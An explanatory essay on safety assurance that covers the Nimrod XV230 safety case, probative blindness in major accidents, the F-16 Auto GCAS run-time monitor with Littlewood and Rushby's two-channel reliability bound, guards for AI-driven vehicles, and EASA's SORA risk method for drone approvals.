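Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 30 years without failure gives, on its own, only about an even chance of another 30. Part of the record also predated the refuelling equipment, so it could not show whether that equipment would spill fuel onto the duct. The RAF also began to use its ageing Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s.

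There had also been warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". Meanwhile the MOD was trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. One former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 people who wanted promotion needed to be on top of their budgets, whereas before it had been airworthiness.

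### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. They studied it in the Boeing 787 battery failures, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and a series of deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. They also discuss the Nimrod in the paper, but not as one of these four cases.

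For each accident, they listed the safety activities described in official reports and related documents. They counted an activity as blind only if none of four other explanations fitted: nobody had carried it out, it had revealed the danger but people failed to act, nobody had expected it to reveal anything, or it had nothing to do with the accident. Sixteen activities or groups of activities qualified. Finally, they coded the passages about each one to look for common patterns.

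Their working test requires that people meant the activity to provide new information about safety, and that it left decision makers' beliefs unchanged. This is too broad on its own, because a careful inspection of a safe aircraft should also leave beliefs unchanged. A more useful test is whether the activity would have given a different result if the aircraft had been dangerous.

The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every one for defects, but at a resolution too coarse to show them. The aircraft's safety assessment estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, the fleet should have had about 0.000005 such events in its first 52,000 flight hours, but it had two.

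The crew of Deepwater Horizon were testing whether a cement barrier would keep oil and gas out of the well. If it held, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose. The crew attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect" rather than a failed barrier, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe, where the pressure stayed low. They accepted this result even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died.

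Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Before the previous shuttle mission, a report had put the chance of losing foam from that part of the fuel tank at 1%. The report left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance at 10%. During Columbia's last flight, a computer model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought the model overestimated it and judged the damage acceptable. They had serious doubts about this conclusion, but most of those doubts were left out as it was passed up to the managers. The managers also wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have wanted proof that it was safe.

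Four people died while installing insulation under the Australian programme. Its risk workshops had left people less aware of the danger than before. Officials began with concerns about training and workplace safety, but these did not make it into the final list of risks.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. They offer these as hypotheses, and the Nimrod provides at least some evidence for each:

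| Condition | What happened with the Nimrod |
|---|---|
| People already believe the system is safe | Staff thought it was "safe anyway" after 30 years |
| Compliance replaces safety as the aim | The safety case became a tick-box exercise |
| Success means finding no problems | The MOD wanted to document its existing confidence in the aircraft |
| People want certainty and closure | BAE Systems presented unfinished work as complete |
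| The team lacks the capacity to do the work | A relatively junior person managed the task |
| Safety staff work apart from designers and operators | Nobody at RAF Kinloss took part |
| Problems are hard to fix once found | The aircraft was already in heavy use while budgets fell |

### The limits of hindsight

The close match in the table is also a reason for caution, because Rae and Alexander studied no projects without an accident, and they think these conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. Suppose one project in 100 is heading for an accident, and the conditions are present in all of those projects and in 80% of safe ones. Finding the conditions in a project would then raise its probability of an accident only from 1% to about 1.25%. The conditions are therefore a poor way to predict accidents, even though they may cause them.

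The study also relies on reports by investigators who knew the outcome of each case, and it accepts their explanations of cause without question. Witnesses have hindsight too. When someone says "I should have known" after an accident, the statement is evidence of what they think now, but much weaker evidence of what they could have known before it.

Rae and Alexander also have to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because no one can tell an honest mistake from negligence by the record of someone's actions. This assumption fits only part of the Nimrod case. QinetiQ and the project team may have sincerely believed that the work was complete, but Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems knew how much remained and chose not to disclose it, a problem that better methods of analysis would not have solved.

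Haddon-Cave's strongest evidence depends little on hindsight. Anyone who read the reports in 2004 could have counted the open hazards and found H73 among them. His conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is less certain. The MOD did not respond adequately when the duct ruptured on the other Nimrod, and it might not have responded any better to a well-written warning.

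### The case against safety cases

Safety cases had critics besides Haddon-Cave. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the objections of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and probably the best-known critic. She argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because authors start from the claim that a system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Authors also often start after the design is complete, when a serious problem would be expensive to fix, and they can end up treating the document as the goal.

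Tim Kelly of the University of York called one result of starting late the "apologetic safety case". Nobody wants to pay for a redesign, so whoever writes the case admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. Haddon-Cave adds that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices, and that he had seen argument diagrams several yards long. Such detail can make readers confident in an argument they haven't checked.

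The work also takes skilled people away from improving the design. Rae and Alexander call safety activity that hides problems a "particularly galling misuse of good engineers". The Nimrod's owners paid for years of analysis without moving the duct. But designers need to know what to fix, and an aircraft may have hundreds of possible hazards. A safety case that identified H73 as the most urgent would have been a good use of engineers' time. The objection therefore applies most strongly to safety cases that produce no new knowledge.

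Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases". Rae and Alexander say that he overlooked the confusion a new name would cause, but they agree that the wording matters. An open hazard, which is an embarrassment in a document meant to show that an aircraft is safe, becomes a useful finding if the document is meant to show which risks need attention.

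The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. The Ministry of Defence's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published for the 20th anniversary in September 2026, lists the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, among the most significant results. It also credits the Review with a stronger safety culture, though this is the department's judgement of its own progress.

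### Hawkins's method

Hawkins accepts the main criticisms but thinks that engineers can meet them with a better process, without new notations or software. The method has six stages:

1. Write one level of the argument about the system's risks.
2. Look for reasons to doubt it.
3. Decide how to deal with each doubt.
4. Carry out those decisions.
5. Give the case to independent reviewers, more than once if necessary.
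6. Monitor the case and update it when the system or its use changes.

The people writing the argument repeat the first four stages at every level, so they have to challenge each claim before they build on it. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the next level divides this into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before developing these claims, the writers might ask whether there is a fourth risk. These challenges serve the same purpose as defeaters. If a challenge reveals a fault before the pump is built, the engineers can change the design.

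Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. "The duct cannot ignite leaking fuel" is a claim about risk, while "qualified engineers inspected the duct" is a reason to trust the evidence for it. If a safety case mixes the two, readers can miss the hazard among pages about staff training and procedures.

The method would have required the people writing the Nimrod safety case to challenge any claim that fuel could not reach the duct, which the history of leaks gave them obvious reason to doubt. It would also have stopped them from moving on while H73 remained open. But they couldn't have started early, because the aircraft had entered service in 1969. For old equipment, John McDermid and Kelly advised against reconstructing the safety case that engineers should have written decades before. They recommended starting with how people use the equipment now and which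 of its hazards lack adequate controls.

QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent reviewer, but it approved reports it had not read. Besides independence, a reviewer needs time to examine the evidence, access to the people who use the system and the authority to refuse approval. A reviewer who expects to lose the next contract after refusing is not very independent, so the customer also has to want a real answer.

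### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Hawkins judges that some current safety cases are good, but that organisations use many more ineffectively. This is an expert's opinion about quality, and it doesn't establish whether even the good ones reduce accidents. The insulin pump example illustrates how to follow the method but doesn't show that the method works better than the alternatives.

Rae and Alexander report very limited evidence that safety analysis techniques are effective, and say that the results vary greatly with who carries out the analysis. They cite an estimate by Barton and Rae that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that the safety work should reasonably have identified but didn't. If the estimate is right, better lists of hazards would address only a minority of accidents.

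There is also little support for relying on strict development procedures instead. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains why software standards rely on them. Testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of about one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, but the most critical aircraft software needs a rate at least 100,000 times lower. The standards address this gap by requiring stricter procedures for more critical software. Habli and colleagues quote McDermid's 2001 assessment that the evidence did not show that stricter procedures lowered failure rates, though he did not consider this conclusive. They propose an explicit argument about how the software itself behaves. This is a sensible response to the gap, but the weak evidence for procedures does not show that such arguments prevent accidents.

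It would take a long time to learn from accident statistics whether good safety cases make aircraft safer. Suppose aircraft without safety cases have one serious accident every 100,000 flying hours, and good safety cases would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4.5 million flying hours in each of two equal groups, with about 70 accidents in total. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as better maintenance at organisations that write good safety cases.

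A controlled experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could plant known faults in a design and give several teams the same number of hours to work on it. Half the teams would write a safety case and the other half would only review the design. Counting the faults each team found would test whether writing a safety case helps engineers discover hazards. To learn whether writing one also makes systems safer, the researchers would have to let the teams change the design and charge them for every change.

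## Auto GCAS: protection built into a fighter aircraft

The US Air Force built protection into the F-16 fighter, whereas the Nimrod's safety case left the aircraft unchanged. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that such accidents account for a quarter of the Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years and are the leading cause of death in its fighters.

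The Air Force first tried warnings. A warning had to come early enough for the pilot to notice it and react, so it often sounded when the pilot was about to pull up anyway, and pilots learned to ignore the warnings. Pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed them. Extra training did not help either.

### How a recovery works

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout the flight. Griffin and colleagues describe four steps:

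1. **Predict the recovery.** The software calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The manoeuvre is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual.
2. **Scan the terrain.** The software finds the aircraft's GPS position on a stored map of ground heights and selects a fan-shaped area ahead. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
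3. **Compare the two.** If any part of the predicted path touches the profile, the software requests a "fly-up".
4. **Recover.** A component called the flight control coupler rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up, cancelling the pilot's inputs if necessary.

The software compares the ground with the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, rather than with its current path. It can delay the recovery as long as the recovery path would still clear the ground.

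Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to roll level. It loses 100 m of height in that second. Of the 5 g pull, about 1 g only balances gravity, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards. The height lost in the pull-up is then about

v²(1 − cos 30°)/4g = 200² × 0.134/39.2 ≈ 137 m.

The recovery must therefore begin about 240 m above the ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 440 m. A pilot who starts the same recovery at 350 m clears the ground by more than 100 m. The warning would already have sounded, but the automatic system would not have intervened.

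### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If a fly-up might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system stays inactive. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, "do no harm" means the system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. "Do not interfere" means pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

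Preventing collisions is Auto GCAS's last priority because unnecessary fly-ups can make pilots less safe. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that pilots who experience them may switch the system off and lose its protection. An unexpected fly-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. The software therefore does nothing when it cannot determine that a fly-up would help.

This order of priorities leaves some residual risk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. If the remaining 2% are as deadly as the rest, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

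### From a test aircraft to the fleet

Engineers built the earliest version in the mid-1980s to protect an experimental F-16 during other research. It used radar to measure the height of the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 they replaced the radar measurements with a digital map, and in 1998 they demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16. But the necessary hardware was too expensive for the whole fleet. In 2001 an F-16 without the system crashed, killing a test pilot and a photographer. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a later commander of the pilot's squadron as saying that a fly-up could have saved them.

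By 2005 the Air Force had upgraded its newer F-16s enough to run Auto GCAS without further hardware. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates serious work on an operational version to early 2007, after the Pentagon ordered a reduction in the main causes of accidents. The developers decided early that the system had to be "nuisance free".

Flight tests began in 2009 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. Griffin and colleagues report that the tests showed the system would prevent every type of wheels-up ground collision in the F-16's history without hampering the aircraft's missions. But test pilots choose their dives in advance, so real emergencies could differ from the tests.

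In *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, Doby (2014) announced that the Air Force would begin fielding Auto GCAS that autumn. It reached the F-35 fighter in 2019. The latest official count, from AFRL, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and says that more than 600 F-16s carry the system. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its figures.

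Calling an event a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft fell towards the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it level and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. The judgement is easy in that case, but less certain when a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later. Even so, a few clear saves are better evidence of benefit than most safety cases contain.

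Other forces are now buying Auto GCAS. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s.

About 1,400 older F-16s had analogue flight control computers, which could not run the software. Changing the analogue circuits would mean repeating their safety tests in simulation and in flight, and a new digital computer would cost too much. Griffin and colleagues describe a compromise that puts small digital processors into spare slots in the old computer. The processors add their commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before those signals reach the old circuits. Because the circuits stay the same, the existing evidence for them remains useful, and engineers can concentrate on testing the new parts and the connection.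 Griffin and colleagues estimated that the upgrade would pay for itself in 2.5 to 5.5 years, depending on the number of aircraft.

### Moving the burden of proof

Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor that guards against mistakes by a human pilot, and the same arrangement can guard against mistakes by a neural network. One common form is the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller does the normal work, a simple controller can keep the system safe, and a switch gives control to the simple controller while it can still recover the system. In an F-16, the pilot is the complex controller, the automatic roll and pull-up is the simple controller, and the comparison with the terrain is the switch.

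Engineers must show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the recovery works from every state in which it may begin, and that the complex controller cannot block the recovery. They do not have to prove that the pilot will never dive at the ground, and the same would be true of a neural network if it flew the aircraft instead.

The designers of Auto GCAS divided this burden further, requiring stricter proof that the system does no harm than that it prevents collisions. The flight control coupler can move the aircraft against the pilot's wishes, so it must meet the strictest flight safety standards and run on redundant hardware. The map and the prediction software may run on ordinary computers, and separate integrity checks confirm that they are working properly before the coupler acts. If the map computer fails, the pilot loses protection, but the fault should not cause a fly-up.

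*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that guidelines for airliners allow a similar exchange. A main system at level C and a monitor at level A can together provide a function that needs level A, the highest level of assurance. The monitor can be small enough for engineers to examine completely.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby studied how much safer a monitor makes a whole system. Their answer grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is much simpler and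 does not depend on software.

Let a be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand. For the simple channel, let b be the probability that it is not perfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that would make it fail on some demand. If the simple channel is perfect, the two can never fail together. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel does. Then

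P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = a × b.

With a = 1/1,000 and b = 1/100, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000.

The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a fixed property of the simple channel's design. Learning that the simple channel has a fault does not make the complex channel any more likely to fail on a given demand.

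Two failure rates do not combine in this way, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel fails on one hard demand in ten and never on an easy one, so each has a failure rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. In general,

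P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities that each channel fails on a given demand. The covariance is positive when both tend to struggle with the same demands. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs could not be assumed to fail independently. The warehouse owner's estimate of one joint failure in a million depends on exactly this assumption.

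The bound still holds in the example with hard demands, but it doesn't help there. Both channels are certain to be imperfect, so b = 1 and the bound is just one in 1,000. The bound is useful only when the simple channel has a real chance of being perfect.

The exact values of a and b are also unknown, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked, since one misunderstood requirement could cause faults in both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in a later paper. Littlewood and Rushby's own solution adds a term C for causes common to both channels, so the bound becomes approximately C + ab. They suggest C = 1/100,000, which doubles the estimate in the example to one failure in 50,000. If both a and b fell to 1/10,000, their product would be only one in 100 million, but C would keep the total near one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, looking for shared mistakes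 is therefore more useful than improving either channel.

The value of b is also hard to establish. Engineers can support it with a simple design, a proof and a long series of successful tests, and a single failure in the final tests would refute the claim of perfection. But Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, and their 1/100 is a cautious judgement, not a measurement. So low a value would not be justified for Auto GCAS, because it relies on a map and GPS that can be wrong and does nothing in uncertain cases.

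### Unnecessary interventions

Adding a monitor creates a new way to fail, because the monitor can intervene when nothing is wrong. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyses a car with a neural network that detects obstacles and a second component that detects unfamiliar images. The car misses a hazard only if both components fail to respond, but it brakes unnecessarily if either one raises a false alarm.

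Even a tiny error rate can matter, because a monitor can raise a false alarm every time it checks. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving.

A false alarm nearly contributed to a disaster on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor was set to treat implausible roll rates, those above 40 degrees per second, as a sign of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor had worked as specified, but the specification did not allow for an aircraft that really was rolling that fast.

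Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A faulty computer had failed to pass on its commands to the fuel pumps. Another component could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier.

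They conclude that a monitor is "only as good as the properties that it monitors". Designers can tolerate more false alarms when the response is mild. A mistaken fuel warning makes the pilots run through a checklist, but a mistaken reset can blind them during an emergency.

### Guards that need to recognise the world

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether a guard itself needs AI. A guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed block of airspace doesn't need it, because ordinary navigation equipment can measure the drone's position and ordinary guidance software can turn it back.

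A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but it needs the positions of other road users. If those positions come from the neural network that the driving system uses, any pedestrian the network fails to detect will also be missing from the safety check. The check could then treat an occupied road as empty, even if its calculations are correct.

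A separate network with different training data may catch some of these errors, but nobody has a practical way to prove that the two will fail independently. Combining several sensors can also go wrong. The sensors on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the car's software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and so never correctly predicted her path.

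The guard could instead be a simple automatic brake that does not use AI. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this mainly addresses collisions straight ahead, but there are many other kinds of accident. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. The car's main system must also avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brake, so the guard can make the car drive worse even when it never intervenes.

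The paper proposes putting another safety system between the main system and the brake. This middle layer could use AI with its own perception, and change lanes or slow down before an emergency develops. It would need only modest assurance, because it is meant to make harsh braking rare, and the conventional brake would still provide the final protection. The paper also suggests different guards for different conditions, such as radar braking in dense traffic and cameras that look further ahead on motorways. Somebody would then have to show that the car can reliably identify which conditions it is in. The designs are sensible, but the paper does not test them on a car.

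A car has no simple safe state. A reactor can shut down and an F-16 can climb away from the ground, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that swerves may hit somebody else. Heavy aircraft cannot pull up as sharply as fighters, so one escape manoeuvre does not suit all aircraft either. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes tests of software that considers three or five escape paths. Every extra option makes the guard more complicated and a claim of perfection less believable. Sometimes changing the setting is easier. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, for example, could have a much simpler guard than one that shares the road.

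### What a formal proof can guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For Auto GCAS, engineers might prove that the software requests a fly-up whenever the predicted recovery path touches the terrain profile. The proof would cover every combination of speed, bank angle and terrain in the model, including those no test pilot would think to try.

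The case for such proofs is strong because testing can never cover every dive, and a billion hours of testing is not feasible. A computer can check each step of a proof, so a regulator does not have to trust the engineer who wrote it. When engineers change the program, they can often rerun the check instead of repeating months of flights, which makes it easier to improve a system while keeping its evidence up to date. Littlewood and Rushby describe tools that generate a monitor from a formal specification, along with good grounds for believing that the monitor is correct. Because the proof concerns the monitor, it can be useful even if nobody understands the neural network that the monitor guards. Such a proof is probably the closest engineers can come to ensurance in Dstl's sense of a guarantee.

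However, as Rushby explains on his SRI International page, formal verification shows only that one model agrees with another. The rest of the assurance case must show that the models match the program on the aircraft and the world it flies in. The software can satisfy the theorem and still let the aircraft crash if the stored map omits a new radio mast, or if the aircraft cannot pull up as hard as the model assumes. In the earlier example, a pull of 4 g instead of 5 g would increase the height lost in the pull-up from 137 m to about 182 m, so an aircraft with a 30 m margin would hit the ground.

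It is hard to specify what a neural network should do. A proof that small changes to a picture will not alter a network's answer does not help if the original answer is wrong. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical definition of which pictures contain one. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" aim to provide guarantees for AI systems more generally, but Bloomfield and Rushby call them speculative in their 2025 revision.

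A proof is still valuable when engineers can check its assumptions separately. For an F-16, they can measure the pull-up in flight and compare the map with a survey, which is far less work than testing every possible dive. The map also stays accurate because mountains don't move. A car's guard needs equally accurate positions for pedestrians, who may move before the car finishes its calculation.

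## Drone approvals: grading protection and proof separately

The designers of Auto GCAS demanded stronger proof that it would do no harm than that it would prevent collisions. Aviation authorities also demand stronger proof for riskier drone flights. They give each safety measure one grade for how much protection it provides and another for how well the operator has proved that protection, and only the lower grade counts.

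Many authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), in September 2025. A British version took effect in April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). Australia's regulator, CASA, has required its own adaptation for complex drone flights since 11 May 2026.

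In the EU, SORA covers drone flights that are risky enough to need approval but don't need full aircraft certification, which is required for carrying passengers. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets targets of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million hours. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the collision limit is one per billion hours. EASA chose these figures so that drones would be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft.

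### From a flight to a level of risk

Suppose a company wants to use a drone to inspect roofs in a town. The drone is 2 m across, weighs 15 kg and can fly at 30 m/s. The company first describes the flight, including the area the drone might reach if something went wrong.

It then scores the risk to people on the ground from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the population density in the most crowded part of the area below. Each tenfold increase in density adds a point, so this drone scores 3 over remote land, 6 over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre and 7 over a dense city centre. The company can lower the town score to 5 because most people are indoors and a drone under 25 kg is unlikely to come through a roof.

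Air risk has four classes, from a, where the drone should almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to d, where such encounters are common. Suppose this flight is in class b. If the drone flies beyond the pilot's sight, it needs some way to detect and avoid other aircraft. The requirements are stricter in classes c and d.

The ground score and the air class together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL):

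| Air class | Ground score 2 or less | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The inspection flight is at SAIL IV. The level determines how strictly the company must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. It also determines who must vouch for the drone's design. The difference between neighbouring levels is large:

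| SAIL | Objectives with no proof required | Low | Medium | High | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Designer's statement may be enough |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Designer's statement may be enough |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | EASA verification report |

The company must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area. It then collects its evidence in what EASA calls a comprehensive safety portfolio, which is a safety case with much of its structure fixed in advance.

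### Integrity, assurance and robustness

In SORA, the integrity of a measure is how much it reduces the risk, and its assurance is how certain people can be that it really does so. Integrity is the product of ensurance, although SORA doesn't use that word. The two grades combine into a third, called robustness, which equals the lower of them:

| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
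|---|---|---|---|
| **Low integrity** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Medium integrity** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **High integrity** | Low | Medium | High |

For low assurance, the operator only has to declare that the measure is good enough, though the authority may ask for evidence later. For medium assurance, the operator must also have supporting evidence, such as test results, and normally submits it with the application. An operator who follows a method EASA has published may not have to submit the evidence unless the authority asks. For high assurance, the authority or a body it has appointed checks the claim.

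### What a better parachute earns

The company can lower its ground risk score by fitting a parachute. A parachute of medium integrity cuts the risk to people below by about 90%. One of high integrity cuts it by about 99% and opens automatically. Medium robustness takes one point off the score and high robustness takes off two, but low robustness earns nothing. For the inspection drone, the possible results are:

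| Parachute | Proof | Robustness | Ground score | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 5 | IV |
| Cuts risk by 99% | A declaration | Low | 5 | IV |
| Cuts risk by 50% | EASA has verified it | Low | 5 | IV |
| Cuts risk by 90% | Designer's tests | Medium | 4 | III |
| Cuts risk by 99% | Designer's tests | Medium | 4 | III |
| Cuts risk by 90% | EASA has verified it | Medium | 4 | III |
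| Cuts risk by 99% | EASA has verified it | High | 3 | II |

If the company has good test results for a parachute that cuts the risk by 90%, replacing it with a 99% parachute earns no further credit until EASA verifies the new one. Paying EASA to verify the 90% parachute would not raise the grade either, because the parachute's level of protection would then be the limit. A parachute that only halves the risk earns no credit, however strong the proof.

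A rough calculation shows why a point is worth so much. EASA assumes that a crashing drone of this size endangers anyone within an area of about 65 m². At 5,000 people per square kilometre there are 0.005 people per square metre, and about a tenth of them are outdoors. If every hit is fatal, the drone can meet the target of one death per million hours only if its crash rate is no more than

10⁻⁶ / (0.005 × 65 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00003 per hour,

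or one crash in 32,500 hours. With a 90% parachute, the drone could crash once in 3,250 hours, and with a 99% parachute once in 325.

The parachute also reduces how much flying it would take to prove the drone safe through flight tests alone. By the same arithmetic as for the warehouse detector, showing a rate of one crash in 32,500 hours with 95% confidence would take about 97,000 hours without a crash, while showing one in 325 hours would take about 970. The parachute would need its own tests, but if it either works perfectly or fails completely, 299 consecutive successful openings would support the 99% figure. SORA doesn't require operators to prove these rates by flying, but concentrating the proof on one simple part, as with a run-time monitor, takes less testing.

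A parachute only helps if it doesn't fail along with the drone. EASA therefore says that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and make the parachute less effective. For example, a parachute that draws its power from the drone's main battery would not help if that battery died.

The lower-grade rule doesn't always give designers a regulatory reward for building a better parachute. A 98% parachute would prevent four-fifths of the deaths that a 90% parachute allows, but both earn one point. The rule is still reasonable, because operators use the points to justify weaker proof elsewhere. If a company could claim two points for an untested parachute, it could fly at SAIL II with a less reliable drone, and people below would have little protection if the parachute failed.

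### Changing the flight

The company can also reduce the proof it needs by avoiding people, for example by flying over a market square only when the market is closed. Cutting the number of people at risk by about 90% takes one point off the score, and a 99% cut takes off two if the authority validates the claim. The crew can also take off one point by watching the ground and steering around people. A drone less than 1 m across with a top speed of 25 m/s would start one point lower.

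The most effective option is to keep the public out of the area. If only people involved in the flight can enter, the ground score falls to 1 and the flight drops to SAIL II, even without a parachute. But the closed area must include a buffer where a failing drone could land. Under EASA's simplest rule, the buffer must be at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a flight at 50 m needs at least 50 m of empty ground on every side, which is easy to arrange at a quarry but difficult in a town.

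A parachute can make the buffer larger. A drone descending under a parachute from 100 m at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind carries it 160 m in that time. EASA requires the operator to recalculate the buffer after adding a parachute. If the new buffer includes a more crowded street, the ground score may rise again.

Sometimes reducing the ground risk doesn't lower the SAIL. In air class c, the inspection flight stays at SAIL IV with any of the parachutes in the table. The company would do better to keep the drone in sight, or to post observers who watch for aircraft, because either can usually lower the air class by one.

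A lower SAIL can also increase the proof needed elsewhere. Suppose the inspection takes place within a kilometre of a stadium holding 50,000 people. At SAIL IV, the measures that keep the drone inside its area need only low robustness. They need medium robustness at SAIL III and high robustness at SAIL II, which EASA must verify. A less reliable drone is more likely to go out of control, so the company needs better proof that it won't reach the stadium.

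### The American approach and Part 108

According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, US operators must obtain a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. They must also show how the drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO had recommended that the FAA explain more clearly how applicants can meet its requirements. The FAA updated its website in response, but the recommendation remains open. SORA applicants also need permission, but they can work out the required level of proof before they apply.

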